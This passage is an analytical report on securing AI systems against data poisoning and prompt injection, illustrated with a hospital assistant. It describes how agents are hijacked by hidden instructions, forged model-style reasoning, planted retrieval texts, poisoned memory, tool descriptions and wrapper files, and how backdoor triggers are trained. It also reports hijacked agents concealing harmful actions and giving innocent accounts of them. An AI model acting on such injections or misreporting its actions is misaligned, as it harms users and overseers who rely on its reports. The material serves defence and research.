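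Newer surveys do little to settle the matter. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Respondents with a background in security tended to be more concerned about attacks, but there was no significant link between concern and a background in machine learning. If this pattern held more widely, low concern among model developers would partly reflect their training and be weak evidence of low risk. But the sample is too small to establish this, and one of the two measures of machine-learning background only narrowly missed statistical significance.

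In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), based on 15 interviews, one participant raised data poisoning. The paper also describes companies that could not assure clients their AI was secure because they could not get that assurance from their own vendors. A larger World Economic Forum survey, cited in *AI Security Priorities*, found in 2025 that only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment. The survey did not ask specifically about poisoning, but an organisation that makes no checks is unlikely to find a backdoor.

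### From private classifiers to the open web

The companies in the 2023 questionnaire mostly built their own, fairly small models. More than half of respondents worked with inputs of at most 1,000 features (the individual values that describe each case). The researchers did not recruit people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the sample leaves out many organisations that now build applications on someone else's language model.

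The argument about access still holds for the hospital's own fine-tuning data, because its pharmacists write the questions and answers and an outsider cannot easily change them. It does not hold for the underlying model's pretraining data, because anyone can publish a web page, though getting that page into the training set may or may not be easy. The objection to attacks that alter 10–30% of the data is also weaker now. Nobody could write a tenth of the web, but later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the data.

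An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can't use feature collision, which requires computing f, but a simple backdoor needs no such calculation. Cinà and colleagues point out in their shorter article that the sticker attack on road signs requires virtually no knowledge of the target model. Someone who writes poisoned documents for a language model doesn't need it either. If the hospital fine-tunes a model that anyone can download, the attacker also knows more than in the 2021 test of unknown networks, and can rehearse on a downloaded copy. This is closer to the condition in which the strongest image attack succeeded 85% of the time.

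An outsider who plants a page today still does not know which filters the developer will apply, what other data will surround the page, or how post-training will change the result. The argument that attackers have easier methods also still holds for an attacker with one victim in mind. The case for treating this as a secondary risk is therefore strongest for a single organisation that trains a small model on data it wrote itself. It is much weaker for a widely used model trained on the web, and it barely applies to an assistant that reads web pages and email while it runs.

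### What evidence would change a sceptic's priorities

A sceptic who objects that studies give attackers unrealistic access should accept an experiment that does not. With a developer's permission, researchers could act as outsiders, publish harmless marked documents through channels open to anyone, and check whether the documents reached a production model's training set and changed its behaviour. They would need to report the money and time they spent, so that others could compare these with what a phishing campaign requires.

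The test would have to meet the standard that Schwarzschild and colleagues set. The attacker should not know the details of the victim's training, and the researchers should choose targets at random and run enough trials to get a stable success rate. The developer should also use its normal filters and post-training. A high success rate under those conditions would be hard to attribute to an artificial test setup.

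Learning whether attacks go unnoticed requires auditing systems that nobody suspects. If auditors find no backdoors in n randomly chosen models, using a method that never misses one, they can say with 95% confidence that the share of backdoored models is below roughly 3/n. For 300 models, that limit is 1%. If the method catches only half of all backdoors, the limit doubles to 2%. Finding several backdoors would be a strong reason to move money towards detection. A large audit that found none would support the sceptics far better than a short list of reported incidents does.

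The argument that attackers have cheaper alternatives would need revising if investigators found a group that had working passwords for a company's systems and used them to alter its training data instead of stealing its files. It would also need revising if criminals began to sell data poisoning as a service, since a market price would show that buyers wanted it and what it cost.

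## The case that ordinary data and software security covers most of it

A group that used stolen passwords to alter a company's training data would be committing an ordinary break-in, and security teams have decades of practice at preventing those. Some specialists therefore argue that existing protections for data and software also apply to AI, and that an organisation should use these first and pay for new ones only where they fall short. These specialists accept that compromised data can do serious harm, and their argument does not depend on how often it happens.

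Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, works this position out in detail. He argues that US policymakers fixed on the quantity of training data in the late 2010s, then swung to model weights (the parameters), and risked neglecting everything else each time. He proposes looking at seven components together:

- training data
- testing data
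- the model itself
- its architecture, meaning the layout of its layers and the route data takes through them
- its weights
- application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other programs exchange data with the model
- software development kits (SDKs), packaged code that connects an app to the model

APIs and SDKs are code, but Sherman includes them because data enters and leaves models through them.

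### Matching components to known protections

One way to choose protections is by the state of the data. The hospital's fine-tuning questions may be stored on a server, in transit to a cloud provider or in use in a training run. NIST's general security standards already cover all three states. For example, they include encryption and offline copies for stored data, and account management and monitoring for data in use.

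Another approach starts from the attacker. Sherman uses a US government formula in which risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, and threat combines intent with capability. He imagines a university that fears an industrial espionage firm. The firm is good at breaking into routers but can't decrypt large datasets, and the university has too many devices to secure them all. The university therefore does better to encrypt its health data, keep it offline where possible and isolate the keys. Sherman's remaining approach looks at suppliers and their security.

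He finds that existing security practice could deal with many of the risks, but he names two exceptions. Poisoned training data requires filtering, because encryption and access controls don't help when the data was already bad on arrival. Neural backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with training data or a model's architecture, require new ways of testing how a network behaves.

For malicious data injection, these are very large exceptions. Sherman also says "many", not "most", and does not count or weigh the risks. His university example is about theft, which encryption handles well, but encryption does not stop someone with permission to edit the data from poisoning it. Security specialists treat secrecy and integrity (freedom from unauthorised changes) as separate goals, and *AI Integrity*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that the integrity of AI systems gets too little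 attention. Sherman makes a good case about AI data security as a whole, but how far it extends to injection depends on what each standard measure can catch.

### Controlling who can make changes

Access control limits who may read a file and who may change it, and limiting changes matters more against poisoning. The hospital could let every pharmacist propose questions and answers, let only one data manager add them to the training set, and log each addition. An attacker could then no longer alter the set with a pharmacist's stolen password alone, but could still do so with the data manager's.

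*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, applies the same idea to code. A developer who can bring unreviewed changes into a training run could write a backdoor into the model's architecture. The coalition recommends that two people review such code. Ordinary security therefore covers part of Sherman's backdoor exception, since programmers can read architecture code, unlike weights.

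Ordinary measures work best on software. The coalition tells developers to pin each package to a specific version with a known fingerprint, so that the hospital's system would not automatically install a compromised update to its PDF reader. It also advises against model file formats that can run code when loaded. Pinning also holds back security fixes, so someone has to check and approve new versions regularly.

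### Hashes and signatures

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a mathematical function computes from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and if the function is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with that hash. A buyer can therefore detect a change to the file by comparing two hashes.

A hash alone does not show who published a dataset. If a seller posts a dataset and its hash on the same website, an intruder can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem because the seller signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot forge one. The buyer has to be sure that the public key belongs to the seller, which is why the NSA guidance encourages using trusted certificate authorities. The guidance also advises anyone who revises a dataset to sign the revision.

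Suppose the hospital buys a medical dataset of 1,000 files. For each file fᵢ, the seller computes a hash hᵢ = H(fᵢ). The seller puts the hashes in a list M and signs the list, which produces a signature s. When the files arrive, the hospital runs two checks:

1. Verify(public key, M, s) = true
2. H(received file i) = hᵢ, for every i from 1 to 1,000

Now an intruder alters file 417 on its way to the hospital, changing a 5 mg dose of a blood thinner to 50 mg. The list gives the hash of file 417 as a93e (real hashes are much longer), but the received file produces 07c4. The second check fails for that file and passes for the other 999, so the hospital knows which file to reject. The intruder could also change the hash in the list to 07c4, but then the first check would fail, because the signature belongs to the original list and the intruder can't sign the altered one without the seller's private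 key.

Now suppose one of the seller's employees makes the same change on Monday and the seller signs the dataset on Tuesday. The seller computes the hash from the altered file, so the signed list contains 07c4. The hospital also computes 07c4, so the hash check passes, and so does the signature check. The assistant then learns a dose ten times too high.

The cryptography worked both times. The two checks compare what arrived with what the seller signed, and neither checks whether the dose is right. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is harmless. The same limit applies to web scraping, where integrity controls, Sherman notes, catch only changes made after collection.

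Signatures on models have the same limit. The coalition recommends checking a model's signature after training, before deployment and while the model is in use. It also wants developers to sign checkpoints, the copies of a model they save during a long training run. An insider could alter a recent checkpoint and force a restart, and training would continue from the altered copy. Verifying the checkpoint's signature before resuming would reveal the change, unless the insider also had the signing key.

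If the seller signs the dataset, the hospital doesn't have to trust everyone who handles it between the seller and its own server. An attacker then has to alter the data before the seller signs it, or steal the signing key.

### Provenance records and bills of materials

Hashes and signatures become more useful when an organisation keeps them in a provenance record. The NSA guidance recommends a signed ledger that lets people add new entries but not edit old ones. Each lasting change to a data item, such as cropping an image, gets a new entry describing it.

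The coalition's version lists each source with its exact version, origin, checksums and processing history. The coalition also recommends recording the mixture, the share of training examples drawn from each kind of source. In its example, 80% come from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An insider could raise the forum share to 50% without altering any document. Every file hash would still match, and only a protected record of the mixture would reveal the change.

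Provenance records can also help after malicious data has got past a signature check. In the earlier example of a two-week intrusion, the seller could use the ledger to list every change made during those two weeks and find the last version from before the intrusion. Without the ledger, the seller might only be able to say that it had noticed nothing unusual.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of the components in a program. When researchers find malicious code in a package, an organisation with an SBOM can look up whether it uses that package. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of experts from the member countries' cyber agencies, published minimum elements for an AI version. These fall into seven groups: the inventory itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. A model entry gives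 the producer, a hash of the model file and any earlier model the developer built it from. A dataset entry includes a hash, the creator, and the methods used to collect, process and label the data. If a developer announced that its base model had learned from poisoned data, the hospital could check whether its assistant descended from that model.

This only works once somebody has found the problem. Security software can compare a package version with a database of known flaws, but a poisoned dataset that nobody has reported will look like any other entry. The working group acknowledges that an inventory is not enough on its own and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The inventory can also have gaps where they matter most, because whoever compiles it without access to the model file may enter the file's hash as "unknown".

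The G7 document is voluntary, but *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests it could help organisations meet some duties under the EU AI Act. The AI elements add to the general software elements, which agencies from more than a dozen countries updated in July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, the update replaces a 2021 US list and applies to all software, including AI. It advises organisations to produce these inventories and request them from suppliers.

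### Checking the supplier

Supplier checks can cover what happened to a dataset before it was signed. Sherman calls this "Know Your Supplier", after the customer checks that banks perform. A buyer asks who owns the supplier, where it is incorporated and whether a foreign government could pressure it. If a university website offers datasets, to use his example, the buyer should find out whether the university made them or hosts them for others, and whether outsiders can upload anything they like, since the university's reputation is little assurance if they can.

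The buyer also looks at how the supplier works. Sherman suggests requiring vendors to state how they guard against poisoning, and asking anyone who sells a model to a government agency how they tested it for backdoors. The coalition lists evidence that customers can request from companies that host models, including vulnerability scans, access logs and independent audits. An organisation with hundreds of suppliers can't examine them all equally closely, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises prioritising those responsible for critical security functions.

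Many suppliers will not or cannot answer. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report from Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, describes AI supply chains as increasingly opaque. Sherman concedes that companies keep much of this information to themselves and that free datasets often have unclear histories, but he argues that buyers of ordinary software face the same secrecy and manage it through audits and continuous monitoring. The comparison holds for a supplier's passwords, staff and servers, but it is weaker for the model, because an auditor cannot read weights the way they read source code and has to rely on backdoor scanning or other tests.

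There is little evidence of how widely organisations use these measures. Sherman says only that many organisations may not yet have adopted existing practices, and the World Economic Forum survey mentioned earlier does not show whether organisations verified signatures or asked about training data. Low adoption would strengthen the advice to start with ordinary security, since cheap improvements would remain, but it would also mean that ordinary security protects fewer organisations than it could.

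### Screening the content

Signatures don't verify what a dataset contains, so somebody has to examine it. Under the NSA guidance, organisations should check, as far as possible, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material before they take it in, and then sign it. CPO Magazine's *CISA, NSA, FBI Issue New Guidelines on AI Data Security* objects that such screening is not really possible at the scale large language models need, though it is practical for smaller, single-purpose systems.

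Rough arithmetic supports both halves of that objection. At three-quarters of a word per token, the estimated 11 trillion tokens for one large model come to about 8 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 275,000 years to read them all. The hospital's fine-tuning set might contain 5,000 questions and answers of 200 words each, which a pharmacist could read in about 67 hours at the same speed. Developers' own post-training sets can be much larger than the hospital's, but they are still far smaller than a web crawl, so the same reasoning favours screening them.

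Reviewers can miss tampering even if they read all the data. A pharmacist would probably notice a tenfold overdose, but the NSA guidance warns of subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers and still affect what a model learns.

The agencies largely concede that ordinary security is not enough for web data. Curators of a fixed list of links can publish hashes so that buyers can discard any content replaced later, but a raw crawl has no original, curated version to hash. The guidance suggests trusting an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites, because an attacker would then have to poison many of them. This would also discard true information that appears in only one place. The agencies call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. A hospital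 that downloads a pretrained model has in effect accepted another company's crawl, and can only ask that company how it filtered the data and how well the filter performed in tests.

The hospital also has to deal with documents that arrive while the assistant is running. The coalition recommends defending against indirect prompt injection by authenticating outside data sources and filtering their content for signs of hidden instructions. If an approved supplier sends a signed leaflet that contains such an instruction, authentication lets it through because the supplier and signature are both genuine. The filter may still catch the instruction. If it doesn't, the harm the instruction can do depends on what the hospital allows the assistant to do.

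## The case for building applications that tolerate malicious content

If the hospital's assistant cannot send messages outside the hospital, a hidden instruction in a leaflet cannot make it send a patient's record to a stranger. Some security specialists base their approach on such limits because they expect any application that reads the web, email or shared documents to encounter malicious content eventually, and they don't expect a filter to catch all of it. They want developers to assume that an attack will get through and to limit the harm it can do. The hospital would then spend less effort on proving that a supplier's notice is clean and more on working out what harm the worst possible notice could cause.

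Measurements of the web partly support this expectation. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for almost 4,000 known phrasings of injected instructions. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. An assistant that read 10,000 random pages a day would meet one roughly every 12 days. The true figure is probably higher, because a search for known phrasings misses new ones. However, many of the instructions were defensive. Site operators had put about 80% of the instructions on their own pages, often to stop AI systems from using the content or to expose a visitor as a bot.

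In tests on 13 models, these instructions succeeded in at most 8% of trials when the models received the pages as plain text, and in 0.2–1.1% when they also received the page's structure. But an attacker who targets the hospital can write something better than a stock phrase and email it, instead of waiting for the hospital's assistant to come across a page by chance.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

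Vassilev and colleagues compared prompt injection to SQL injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). But in December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, argues that the comparison leads developers to expect a cure that does not exist.

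Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by giving the database the command and the user's text separately. If a patient types a database command into the surname field, the database stores it as a surname and doesn't run it. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from everything in the prompt. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that anyone can fully fix a language model.

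Developers label the parts of a prompt by source, such as the user or a web page, and train models to give each source a different authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether these labels determine how a model internally represents the text. The researchers put identical passages of web text under different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the label. The researchers then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. On average, the classifier rated that text 85% likely to be reasoning. The figure was 83% when they removed every label and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. The model identified the source of the text by its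 style, even when the label was false.

Style also affects what agents do. The researchers asked agents to summarise a web page containing a hidden order to upload a file of secrets. The order alone succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, success rose to 56–70% on every model. In chat tests with harmful requests, rewording the forged reasoning to remove its style but keep its argument cut success from 61% to 10%. These were OpenAI models from 2025, and later ones may resist this forgery. Ye and colleagues suspect that such improvements come largely from models learning to recognise familiar attacks, which would leave them open to unfamiliar ones.

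*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that covered a broader range of models from the same period. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper calls its results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Even at a rate of 0.5%, though, an attacker who can try hundreds of times may well succeed.

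### False facts planted for retrieval

A false dosage in a leaflet can mislead the assistant without any hidden order, but only if the assistant retrieves the leaflet. The retrieval software converts the question Q and each stored text T into lists of numbers and scores how similar they are:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T do the converting. The model then receives the k texts with the highest scores. A planted text therefore has to score well enough to be among those k, and it has to lead the model to the attacker's answer once it is there.

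A malicious text must resemble the question to be retrieved, and it must also lead the model to the false answer. These aims can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question will score well in retrieval but won't supply the false answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) solved this by writing each text in two parts, one for each aim. The attack added five such texts for each target question to a store of 2,681,468 clean ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. The attack needed no access to the retrieval software or the model.

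The attacker's share of the document store, five texts in 2.7 million, hardly matters here. If the hospital's assistant reads five documents per question and an attacker wrote all five, the rest of the store has no influence on the answer. That is true whatever the model, but the 97% success rate does depend on the model, and *PoisonedRAG* measured it on models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. The paper also assumes that the attacker can get documents into the store, which is easy if the store copies the open web and much harder if two librarians approve every addition.

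*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later method for countering the legitimate documents retrieved alongside the planted one. The planted text mentions the correct answer but says it is out of date, which can lead the model to discount the legitimate sources. The hospital could not simply tell the assistant to ignore such claims, because its guidelines do go out of date.

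An informal experiment in February 2026 showed that current AI products still repeat false claims planted online. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a nonexistent championship. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, the chatbots seemed to treat the claim more seriously for a while.

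Despite Schneier's title, the experiment probably relied on web search rather than training data. Developers do not retrain and release a large model overnight, and Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione* explains that chatbots search the web when their training data holds no answer. If so, one remedy is to remove the page, which would eventually remove the claim.

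Germain also chose an easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that search data for the topic is a flat line, so a single page could dominate the topic. A false claim about a common blood thinner would compete with thousands of medical pages, but one about a new device from a small manufacturer might compete with none. Staff are also most likely to ask the assistant about products they don't know.

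### Memory, tool descriptions and settings files

Some agents keep notes between sessions. Suppose the hospital's assistant reads a false notice on Monday and saves a note that a certain supplier now takes orders at a new address. Staff delete the notice on Tuesday, but the assistant still follows its note on Friday. This is called memory poisoning, and it allows an injection to keep working after its source has been removed. The findings of Ye and colleagues suggest that a note in the model's own style may carry even more authority than the notice did. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) advises keeping an agent's earlier conversations out of later ones when they may contain material from untrusted sources. The hospital could follow that advice by letting the assistant save only what staff have told it, though the assistant would then have to look up many things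 again.

Agents also read short descriptions of their tools, written by the tools' suppliers, to decide when to call them. In tool poisoning, the supplier puts something misleading or malicious in the description. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) counts more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. A description can be harmful without containing an instruction. If two services look up drug interactions and one describes itself as the most complete and up to date, the assistant may choose it every time, and that service's owner can then feed the assistant any results they like.

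An attack can also be split between two files. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) used two text files that accompany a downloaded model. They hid a marker in the wrapper, a script that builds the prompt and formats the answer, and put matching cryptographic values in a settings file that the script reads. The script changed the model's answer only if both matched. An inspector who opened the settings would see meaningless strings, and a check of the model's parameters would find nothing because nobody had altered them.

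Without defences, the planted change took effect in 91% to 100% of cases on the five models in the main test. Each of four defences still let it through in 68% to 82% of cases. These included a scanner for wrappers, a filter for suspicious output, and a digital signature that covered the model but not the wrapper or settings. A signature over the full set of files blocks the attack.

These rates are little evidence about the models, since ordinary code made the change after the model had answered. The changes were also harmless stand-ins, such as an added banner. A version that reordered recommendations took effect only 17% of the time, mainly because few answers contained a list to reorder. The attack also requires a secret key in the victim's runtime settings, and someone who only publishes the files would need some way to put it there. Still, a hospital that verifies a model file should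 also verify everything that came with it. Limits on what the model can do would not help, because the wrapper acts outside the model.

### Least privilege, approval and filters

David C recommends safeguards that do not rely on a language model and that restrict what the system can do, regardless of the text it reads. The general principle is least privilege, giving a program only the permissions its task requires. He cites a simple version from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A glove supplier has no right to look up patients, so the assistant should be unable to do so while reading the supplier's email.

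The rule is easy to apply when tasks can be separated. The hospital can run one assistant that reads outside mail and has no other access, and another that handles appointments and never sees outside mail. But a nurse may ask whether a referral letter means that a patient's appointment should move. Answering requires both an outsider's text and the hospital's private records, a combination the rule would forbid if applied strictly.

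Human approval can cover some of these cases. The assistant proposes to move the appointment, and a clerk confirms. The clerk has to see the proposed action as taken from the software that would carry it out, not the model's summary of it, because contestants in the competition often got agents to give innocent-sounding accounts of what they had done. Agents usually log their actions too, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

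Choosing which actions need approval is hard. In one competition scenario, an agent sorting email marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Few organisations would require approval for marking an email as read, and staff who had to approve every such step would soon do so without checking.

How precisely users phrase their requests also affects how often attacks succeed. A request to pay a particular bill gives an attacker less influence over the agent's actions than a request to do whatever a letter asks. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that generates new attacks against each defence and compares tasks by how much the user leaves for the agent to decide. On its banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user specified everything.

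Filters that look for injected instructions are the obvious alternative to this approach, but they can make an agent much less useful. In the same benchmark, a filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from less than 10% to zero. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attacks generated against the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time. With PIGuard, the hospital would have lost more than a third of the agent's usefulness, and attacks generated against the filter would have succeeded about as often as the fixed attacks did without it.

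### Separating the planner from the reader

A more ambitious design lets the system read untrusted text without letting that text choose its actions. Willison proposed the basic pattern in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed it in 2025 into a system called CaMeL, which also records where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) clearly explains the parts. Suppose a nurse asks the assistant to summarise today's notice from the glove supplier and send the summary to Ward 4.

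1. The planner, a language model, sees the nurse's request and the list of tools but not the notice. It writes a short program: fetch the notice, have it summarised, send the summary to Ward 4.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notice and labels it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The reader, a language model without tools, summarises the notice. The interpreter stores the summary with labels that carry over from the notice.
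4. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the recipient and the labels against the hospital's rules.

If the notice contains an order to email the patient list to an outside address, the order never reaches the planner. It does reach the reader and may mislead it, but the reader has no tools, so it can only produce a bad summary. No step in the program sends out the patient list, and the notice cannot add one.

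The labels deal with a subtler attack. Suppose the nurse asks the assistant to send an order form to the address in the notice. An attacker who wrote the notice can't add a step to the plan but can supply a false address. The address's label shows that it came from outside, so the hospital can require a clerk's approval whenever a recipient comes from an outside source.

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it breaks down when agents delegate tasks to each other. In their demonstration, every agent ran CaMeL. One agent fetched information about job applicants from a database, and a coordinating agent included a summary of it in an instruction to a third agent, which sent messages. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, so its planner read an order that someone had hidden in the database, and it emailed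 the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and by having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains data from a tool.

Peters-Gill and colleagues then tested the arrangements on five models, with 949 injected tasks for each combination. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
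|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks on a standard benchmark with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in performance on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, where using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points on the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding separate channels lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point on those two models.

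Most of the loss comes from fixing the plan before reading the data. If the supplier's notice is a recall of faulty gloves, an ordinary agent could then check which wards have them. A CaMeL agent sends its summary and stops, unless its plan already covered recalls. Some failures were harder to spot. For example, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as normal.

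The 12.9% average overstates CaMeL's benefit for the strongest models, because GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, account for nearly all of it. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on this test CaMeL could not make it safer but could make it less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and the *AutoDojo* results show that an attack designed for a particular defence can succeed where a fixed one fails. The best argument for CaMeL is that its protection does not depend on how the attacker words an instruction, and a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks can't measure the value of this.

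The researchers also tested CaMeL without its rules about labels, so they measured the protection that a fixed plan gives but not the protection against a false address. They acknowledge that the interpreter can also mislabel a value as trusted when untrusted data decided it indirectly.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports less encouraging results from tests of a CaMeL-style control and of Progent, a system of fine-grained permissions for agents' tools. Across five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task for each test, neither produced a clear drop in successful attacks. Progent also cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. They limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, which they built for agents that work through a command line. The command line may explain much of the difference, because it is a single tool that can read, delete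 or send almost anything, so permission to use it allows nearly any action. The design works best when each tool does one narrow thing, as the hospital's appointment system does.

In those tests, *INFUSE* found a measurable improvement only with Meta-SecAlign, a family of models that Meta's researchers trained to resist injected instructions. But the 13 models that contestants hijacked in the public competition included a SecAlign model, so a hospital that used one would still need to limit the model's permissions.

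### False answers and untrustworthy planners

All these defences restrict actions, but an application can give a false answer without taking any action. *CaMeLoT* notes that an injection can still alter a value the reader extracts. If a nurse asks for the maximum dose in a leaflet and the leaflet gives the wrong one, the planner writes a sensible program, the interpreter runs it correctly, and the nurse gets the wrong dose. CaMeL can label the dose as coming from the manufacturer, but it cannot check whether the dose is right.

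People can do harm with false answers alone. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that a man in Oregon and an accomplice took $1.3 million from dozens of women, with the help of manipulated Google AI Overviews that presented him as an American football player. If the allegation is true, Google's system only had to describe him, because the women believed the description and acted on it.

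The hospital can apply the same thinking to answers by limiting which sources may support which claims. It could allow doses only from documents that its pharmacists have approved, let the assistant use suppliers' leaflets for delivery dates and stock numbers, and show the source beside each answer. If a nurse asked about a drug that the pharmacists had not yet reviewed, the assistant would not give a dose. David C accepts that kind of outcome, writing that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

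Limits on permissions also do less against a backdoored model. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planner, but it relies on the planner to follow an honest request faithfully. If poisoned training data has left a backdoor in the planner, a trigger in the nurse's own question could add a step to the plan, and the interpreter would run it. The hospital's rules would still block a message to an outside address, but they would not stop the assistant from cancelling the wrong patient's appointment, because cancelling appointments is part of its job. A hostile tool description can also reach the planner, because Peters-Gill and colleagues count tool descriptions among the planner's trusted information.

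The hospital could require a clerk to confirm every cancellation, which would limit the damage but also remove much of the reason for having the assistant. To let the assistant cancel appointments unsupervised, the hospital needs grounds for trusting the model, which depend partly on how hard it would have been to poison.

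## How much poisoned data an attack needs

The difficulty of poisoning a model depends partly on how much of its training data an attacker has to supply. Researchers used to express this as a percentage. In a 2024 experiment on pretraining, Yiming Zhang and others let the attacker control 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For the 11 trillion tokens that one large model may need, 0.1% is about 6.5 million documents of the same length.

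If an attack requires poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data, using more data makes the attack harder, and sceptics have good reason to call the poisoning of large models impractical. If a fixed number of documents is enough, more data offers no protection and may even help the attacker, because a larger crawl takes in more pages that an outsider could write or alter. That would make the case for treating compromised data as a core risk much stronger.

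### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their datasets. The researchers, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

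The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger, and then several hundred random tokens. A model trained to predict such documents learns that almost any token can follow the trigger.

To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, then

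perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

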